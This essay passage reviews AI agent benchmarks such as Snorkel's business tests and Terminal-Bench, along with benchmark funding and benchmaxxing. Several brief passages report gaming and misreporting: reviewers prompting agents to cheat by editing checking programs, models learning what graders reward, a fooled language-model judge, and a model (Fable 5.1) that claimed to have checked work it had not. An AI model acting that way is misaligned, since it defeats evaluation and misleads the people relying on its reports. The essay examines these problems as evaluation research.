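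The top score on its successor, SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0, was 30.5 percent in late 2026. Snorkel AI's *SnorkelFinance* describes an archived test of 290 questions about companies' annual reports, such as what share of a firm's intangible assets had a limited life. Agents found the numbers in tables and did the arithmetic, and the best scored 81 percent. The best score on SnorkelFinance 2.0 is also much lower, at 25.1 percent. The table lists the leaders on Snorkel's five current business tests, all scored by pass@1.

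| Test | What the agent has to do | Three best scores |
|---|---|---|
| SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0 | Make underwriting decisions that others can audit, from incomplete and scattered evidence | Grok 4.7 30.5%, GLM 5.3 30.4%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 30.0% |
| SnorkelFinance 2.0 | Gather financial evidence, analyse it and comply with rules | Grok 4.6 25.1%, GLM 5.3 21.2%, Grok 4.7 20.2% |
| SnorkelRevOps | Carry out revenue operations, updating business records across several systems and respecting their controls | Gemini 4 Argon 18.4%, Muse Wonder 18.0%, Grok 4.6 15.8% |
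| SnorkelManufacturing | Make decisions from fragments of plant, engineering and supplier records | Muse Wonder 27.8%, GPT-6.1 Sol 19.6%, Gemini 4 Argon 19.5% |
| SnorkelLegal | Work through evidence, procedure and legal authority, then act | Gemini 4 Argon 46.0%, Grok 4.6 40.7%, Muse Wonder 38.3% |

These short descriptions suggest that Snorkel raised the difficulty on two of the three axes by making the environment messier and the output more demanding. The agent no longer finds everything in one tidy database, and in revenue operations it must change records as well as answer questions.

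Strict grading may account for part of the low scores. On GDPval+, Snorkel's collection of professional workplace tasks, an answer passes only if it earns full marks on an expert's rubric. Snorkel AI's *Grok 4.5 Testing Results* (2026) reports pass rates under that rule of 29 percent for Grok 4.5, 22 percent for GPT 5.5 and 21 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,000 tasks. An agent that meets each of 20 independent criteria 95 percent of the time will meet all 20 in only 36 percent of attempts. If Snorkel grades the business tests the same way, many of the failures may be nearly finished work. Being nearly right doesn't help if the agent pays the wrong supplier, but a manager could add a missing paragraph to a report in minutes.

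Snorkel also builds its tasks to be hard for models, so the drop from 91 to 30 percent is a poor guide to how agents would do on an insurer's ordinary applications. High scores can be misleading too. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three other benchmarks of professional work for the research institute Epoch AI. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole job.

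### Legal research with Harvey

Snorkel AI's work with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, shows how builders deliberately choose hard tasks. Snorkel was the data partner for Harvey's BigLaw Bench: Research, which covers US case law in 15 areas of practice. In one task, a buyer has acquired a Delaware company's assets and agreed to pay more later if the business does well. The buyer then moves overheads and salespeople in ways that may reduce the payment. The agent must find the relevant cases, decide whether the buyer broke the agreement, and cite its authorities. Such tasks take a lawyer 10 to 15 hours, according to the notes to Bronsdon's interview with Ratner.

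Harvey first set a threshold below which it considered an answer no use to a lawyer, at roughly 60 percent of the required criteria. A slightly mistaken analysis with good citations can still save a lawyer time. Rather than guess what would be difficult, Harvey then looked for realistic problems on which leading models scored below that threshold even with web search. The threshold is closer to how a lawyer would use a draft than requiring a perfect score, though it would be too lenient for a document going straight to court.

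Guha, Zhang and colleagues observe in *There is no free benchmark* that little is known about the performance and risks of the most widely marketed legal AI tools. Harvey's benchmark can help find weaknesses in the underlying models, but a law firm choosing between finished products would need to test the products themselves.

### Do the same models lead in coding and in business?

Dsouza and colleagues do not compare their ranking with general benchmarks, but Snorkel's leaderboards allow a rough comparison, starting with its two archived business tests. Twenty-six models appear on both the underwriting and the finance list, and the rank correlation between the lists is about 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Among the eleven models that scored above 70 percent on both, the correlation is only about 0.3. An insurer could therefore use a finance test to identify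 weak models, but it would help much less in choosing among the good ones. Some of the difference in how the two lists rank the top models is probably due to chance, because their scores are close.

For coding, the best evidence is the late-2026 index in Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*. It lists eight tests as Snorkel's own: the five business tests, one of general workplace tasks and two of coding. It also ranks 14 models by their combined score on eight benchmarks, which Snorkel does not name beside the ranking. Every model in the top three of Snorkel's own tests is among the 14, so Snorkel probably ran the same models on all eight of its tests, though it does not say so.

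On that assumption, the models that led the coding tests, GPT-6 Astra on Agentic Coding 2.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 on SWE-bench CLI, did not reach the top three on any business test. Grok 4.6 came first in finance, revenue operations and law but did not reach the top three on either coding test. Nemotron 3 Ultra came last in the combined ranking but third in underwriting. That third place may mean little, because only half a point separated the top three and the models below them could be just as close.

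Newer models weaken the contrast. On Snorkel's later lists, Gemini 4 Argon is second on SWE-bench CLI and first in both law and revenue operations, while Muse Wonder is second on Agentic Coding 2.0 and first in manufacturing. Neither is in the top three for underwriting or finance. Those two lists have not changed, perhaps because Snorkel has not yet tested the newer models on those tasks. Because the lists show only the top three places, nobody can calculate a correlation for all 14 models. They do show that a buyer who picked the coding leader would often have missed the best model for the business task.

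Snorkel AI's tests of a single model suggest one possible reason. *Fable 5.1 on Frontier Coding Tasks* reports that Fable 5.1 succeeded in 87 percent of attempts at debugging, where a failing test reveals a mistake at once, but only 18 percent at build and dependency management, where correctness depends more on convention and the model gets no warning until the final check. Business work has many such conventions, and no error message appears when an agent recommends a policy that the insurer does not sell. But the categories were small, with only four debugging tasks. Some models also evidently handle unwritten conventions much better than others, since Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 67 percent of attempts at build and dependency management.

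## What the record of public benchmarks shows

Ratner tells companies not to rely on general scores, yet since February 2026 Snorkel has been paying other teams to build public benchmarks. In the essay that launched the programme, Snorkel AI's Vincent Sunn Chen argues that the best open benchmarks steer AI research as well as measure it. A bank can use a private test of its contracts agent to decide whether to release it, but AI laboratories never see the test. If a public test shows that every leading model fails at some kind of work, the laboratories compete to fix the problem, and the bank may eventually get a better model. Snorkel benefits too, because laboratories that want to raise a low score need training data, which Snorkel sells.

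### Open Benchmarks Grants

Snorkel announced Open Benchmarks Grants on 11 February and committed $3 million to the program. Its partners are Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets; the computing companies Prime Intellect and Together AI; Factory, which makes coding agents; Harbor, a framework for running agent tests; and PyTorch, a machine-learning library. They contribute research, advice and credits for their platforms. Snorkel offered the chosen teams money, help from its experts, engineering support, or a mix of these. In October, it listed experts, research support and computing as parts of a grant, but not cash, so the announced sums probably include services valued at prices Snorkel set.

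Teams can apply at any time, and at launch Snorkel planned to choose projects every quarter. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks should shape the frontier, not just measure it* (2026) sets out what the company looks for. Experts in the field should have validated the tasks, which should cover the field deliberately and leave current models room to improve. The scoring should capture what matters in use. For example, an agent that books the right flight but breaks the fare rules should fail. Snorkel also wants each benchmark to reflect a prediction about where AI is heading and to be easy for other researchers to run and extend.

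More than a hundred teams had applied by April. On 24 July Snorkel AI (2026) named the first six supported projects, including two versions of the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench. Chen announced a tenfold expansion to $30 million on 7 October, in a post titled "Frontier AI is Accelerating. Open Benchmarks Need to Keep Up." According to Snorkel AI's *$30M for the next wave of open benchmarks*, the programme had by then funded or begun more than 25 benchmarks at a dozen institutions. The programme now also offers research fellowships and a "red team" that looks for ways to cheat on a benchmark and reports them first to the benchmark's builders.

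The six members of the steering committee know the subject well, but some have ties to the projects. Christopher Ré co-founded Snorkel, Fred Sala is its chief scientist, and Sala's laboratory at Wisconsin built one of the funded benchmarks. Ludwig Schmidt of Stanford co-wrote *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on that benchmark's second version. Such overlap is common in a small field, but it means members should sit out decisions about their own work.

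### What three of the benchmarks measure

In SlopCodeBench, a coding agent writes a program and then repeatedly extends its own code to meet new requirements. For example, it might first build a tool that books single meetings and later have to add weekly ones. If its first version assumed one date per booking, it must rewrite much of the program or keep adding special cases. The benchmark measures how the quality of the code declines over these rounds. On 24 November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led the leaderboard's main measure, the share of steps solved, with 32.14 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 31.63 percent. The published percentages fit a total of 196 graded steps, which would put the two models one step apart.

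Continual Learning Bench tests whether an agent improves over a sequence of related tasks, where what happens in one carries over to the others. An underwriter who misreads a table of size limits once should not misread it on every later application, and the benchmark measures the same kind of improvement in agents. A strong model might solve the second task without having seen the first, so solving it is not enough to show improvement. The score is therefore an "aggregate reward" and should not be read as a percentage of tasks solved. The best score, +0.196 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, stayed the same between 22 October and 24 November. The top three entries all use models several generations old, so they give little evidence of whether newer models learn better.

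Agents' Last Exam covers long professional tasks whose results an examiner can verify. By July more than 300 industry experts had supplied and checked over 1,500 tasks in 55 branches of industry, and its builders at Berkeley were aiming for 5,000. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize it for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. They argue that the strongest models cost too much for many jobs, so a test of those models should concentrate on fields such as chip design and biology. That makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but their own benchmark leaves out real estate and government, so an estate agent or a city council would learn more from Agents' Last Exam.

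### How fast a test wears out

Terminal-Bench has the longest record among the funded benchmarks discussed here. It gives an agent a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and a task such as repairing a program or configuring a system. A separate program then checks the result.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 came out in November 2025 with 89 tasks. According to Snorkel AI's notes to an interview with Alex Shaw, one of the benchmark's makers, agents solved 20 to 30 percent of the tasks during development and 75 to 80 percent about four months after release. Version 2.1 fixed 28 of the tasks in May 2026. By August its best score was close to 84 percent. In October, *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), from the independent testing company Vals AI, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first at 87.6 percent, less than half a point ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

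The table lists the best scores with their dates, mostly from Snorkel AI's leaderboards. Each row is a separate test, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Tasks | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 83.8% (Fable 5, June 2026) | 87.4% (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 74 | 34.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol, at release in July) | 42.7% (Claude Opus 5, still first in November) |
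| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 64.8% (Claude Opus 5.5, October) | 64.8% (unchanged, November) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | – | 71.2% (Copilot Fusion, November) |
| Agents' Last Exam | over 1,500 in July | 38.2% (Claude Opus 5.5, October) | – |
| Agents' Last Exam 1.1 | – | – | 47.5% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November) |
| SlopCodeBench | – | 28.1% (GPT-5.5, October) | 32.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol, November) |

Even within a row, a rise can reflect when a model was tested rather than when it became available. SlopCodeBench's best score rose between October and November, probably because GPT-5.6 Sol was only tested then, though it had been available since June.

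In its June write-up of Ratner's talk, Snorkel AI expected Terminal-Bench 3.0 to push failure rates "well past 80%." The forecast was wrong for the leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each failed about 66 percent of the time in the first results, which Terminal-Bench's team published in July. Claude Opus 5 then solved 43.5 percent of the tasks, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and so failed about 57 percent. (Snorkel's leaderboard has it slightly lower.) Four of the eight models in the first results failed more than 80 percent of the time, but none of them was near the top. Fable 5 had been out for two weeks when Snorkel published the write-up, so progress after the forecast does not explain the error.

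The mistake barely weakens Ratner's argument that testing lags behind capability. If anything, it shows that benchmark specialists can underestimate the models. The new version still served its main purpose of telling good models apart. The gap between Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points on version 2.1 to 12.7 points on version 3.0.

Terminal-Bench scores are not comparable across versions. Fable 5, running in the same coding software, scored 84 percent on version 2.1, 34 percent on version 3.0 and 45 percent on version 4.0. The Terminal-Bench team explained the last change in its notes on version 4.0, which came out in August. It removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave agents eight hours per task, because some had been failing for lack of time or computing power. Two of the removed tasks had become too easy within weeks, with every model in the latest generation solving them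 in all five attempts. Another two had solutions on the public internet.

Results on version 4.0 alone give a cleaner measure of progress because the tasks are identical. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 44.5 percent for Fable 5, released on 9 June, 53.9 percent for Claude Opus 5, released in July, and 64.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. That is a gain of 20 points in three and a half months. Another gain of that size would bring the best score to about 85 percent, roughly the level at which version 2.1 was no longer very useful for comparing the leading models.

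Agents fail some tasks on hard benchmarks because the tasks themselves are defective. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Ré found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one, the instructions asked for a database query in one dialect and the checking program expected another. Repairing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. A company could therefore have used the faulty version to choose between agents, but it could have been badly misled about how often an agent would succeed. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), the company's researcher Justin Bauer describes finding a few tasks in version 3.0 that nobody could solve as written, though they had passed automatic checks, trial runs by agents and human review before release.

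This record supports a limited version of the evaluation gap. A demanding public coding test now lasts less than a year, and keeping it useful takes constant work. But more than a hundred contributors and reviewers replaced one such test with another that the best models mostly failed. People outside Snorkel who have no training data to sell see much the same problem as Ratner, and their accounts suggest that such replacements are getting expensive. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, one speaker says that some benchmarks now cost millions of dollars and approach saturation within a year or two. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that tests of models' hacking skills are becoming too costly to build, and that some safety testers get days with a new model where they used to get weeks.

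A particular company cannot decide whether to rely on a system from public benchmarks alone. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 58 percent to 37 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scored very slightly lower on SlopCodeBench, another coding benchmark, where the requirements change during the work. The settings differed a little, so a small difference in scores would mean nothing, but a 21-point lead disappeared. A software company whose customers often change their minds could not have learned this from the Terminal-Bench score, and an insurer has even less reason to assume that either result applies to its own files.

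### Practising for the exam

In November 2026 Snorkel published a training result that shows how hard it can be to tell benchmaxxing from real improvement. The benchmark was GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Snorkel trained Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, on 1,105 tasks from its own GDPval+ series. The model made about 102,000 attempts, or about 92 per task. Its pass@1 on the part of GDPval that OpenAI has released rose from 31.9 to 40.7 percent. A language model acting as judge also rated its work above a human expert's in 44.0 percent of comparisons, up from 36.4 percent.

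Some of this is probably real skill. A model trained to build budgets and draft reports should do both better elsewhere. Nothing in the result suggests that Snorkel trained on the test itself, which is different from training on similar tasks.

But the model could have improved partly by learning what this kind of test rewards. It may have learned to produce the expected type of file, or to cover every point a grader is likely to check, whether or not a customer would care. The comparisons with human experts do not rule this out, because a language model judged them, and Snorkel's experience with AlpacaEval showed how such a judge can be misled.

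Snorkel could separate the two explanations by testing the original and trained models on tasks in a quite different format, from companies that had no part in writing GDPval+, and having professionals judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Another gain of about nine points would mean the training taught general skill, while a gain of only one or two would mean most of the original improvement was fit to the test. For now, the most plausible answer is that both explanations are partly right, in unknown proportions. Snorkel also credits the gain to the expert-built tasks working together with a second ingredient, so the whole improvement doesn't measure the value of those tasks alone.

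GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark, but Snorkel AI helps produce Terminal-Bench. The company describes itself as a task author, data partner and financial supporter of Terminal-Bench, and Bauer is one of the benchmark's senior reviewers. His post about the checks ends by advertising Terminal-Bench+, a dataset that Snorkel builds in the same way. An AI lab can therefore buy practice tasks from a company that helps write the benchmark.

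This does not show that Snorkel has leaked anything or changed the tasks to suit its customers. Terminal-Bench's team works in public, and the benchmark's other sponsors include Snorkel's rivals Scale AI and Turing, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But these sponsors all build models or sell data to companies that do, so they share an interest in a test on which training data can raise scores. The team behind Terminal-Bench-Science, a sister project that Snorkel also supports, seems aware of the problem and promises on its site that scientists, "not model developers or data vendors, set the bar." Readers could judge the scores better if developers disclosed whether they had bought training tasks modelled on the benchmark, and if the organizers kept some tasks hidden from all sponsors.

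Ratner would counter benchmaxxing by making benchmarks harder to game and changing them more often, and Terminal-Bench now does both. Before accepting a task, reviewers tell agents to try to cheat on it, for example by editing the checking program, and version 4.1 tightened the checks on all 66 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 65.8 percent on version 4.1, against 64.8 percent on version 4.0, which suggests that cheating had not inflated its earlier score by much. These measures work against tricks and memorized answers but do less against a model that has practised on thousands of similar tasks, since a new version usually involves the same kind of work.

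### Watching agents do real work

Sayash Kapoor and co-authors argued in 2026 for adding what they call open-world evaluations, which are a small number of trials on messy, real tasks where people read closely what the agent did. Such trials cannot rank twenty models, and other researchers may find them hard to repeat. But they can show why an agent failed, including whether the cause was an obstacle that somebody could remove in five minutes. They also need no automatic grader, so the organizers can choose work that is hard to mark.

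Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried something similar at the research institute Epoch AI, giving six models tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities. This is close to the direct check that Ratner's second premise needs, because it compares public scores with performance on one organization's private tasks. It supports his view that a high general score does not make a model good enough for a given employer. However, a research institute is an unusual employer, and the finding does not mean that the index ranks the models in the wrong order.

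Snorkel's own work also shows the value of reading what agents do. *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Schlosser and Aich, 2026) reports that the newer model raised the average success rate on 26 coding tasks from 53 to 71 percent and succeeded on every valid attempt at 15 of them, up from 6. Reviewers who read the older model's attempts had found that it sometimes claimed to have checked its work when it had not, which the scores could not show. A manager deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised would want to know that at least as much as the pass rate.

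John Yang, who helped create the coding benchmark SWE-bench, told TechCrunch in November 2025 that he was a little concerned about benchmarks becoming specific to companies. If every company tests AI on tasks that only it can see, outsiders cannot compare the results or find mistakes, and a seller can publish whichever figures look best. For example, outsiders cannot check Snorkel's 99 percent figure for Rox's graders because they cannot see the emails behind it. Ratner's advice to build private tests encourages company-specific benchmarks, although his grants encourage public ones.

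Companies cannot publish their tests in full, because an insurer's applications and a bank's contracts contain other people's confidential information. They could still address much of Yang's concern by publishing the number of cases, the share that experts judged bad, the instructions given to the grader, and how often the grader agreed with the experts. Outsiders would then know roughly how far to trust a private score without seeing the confidential documents.
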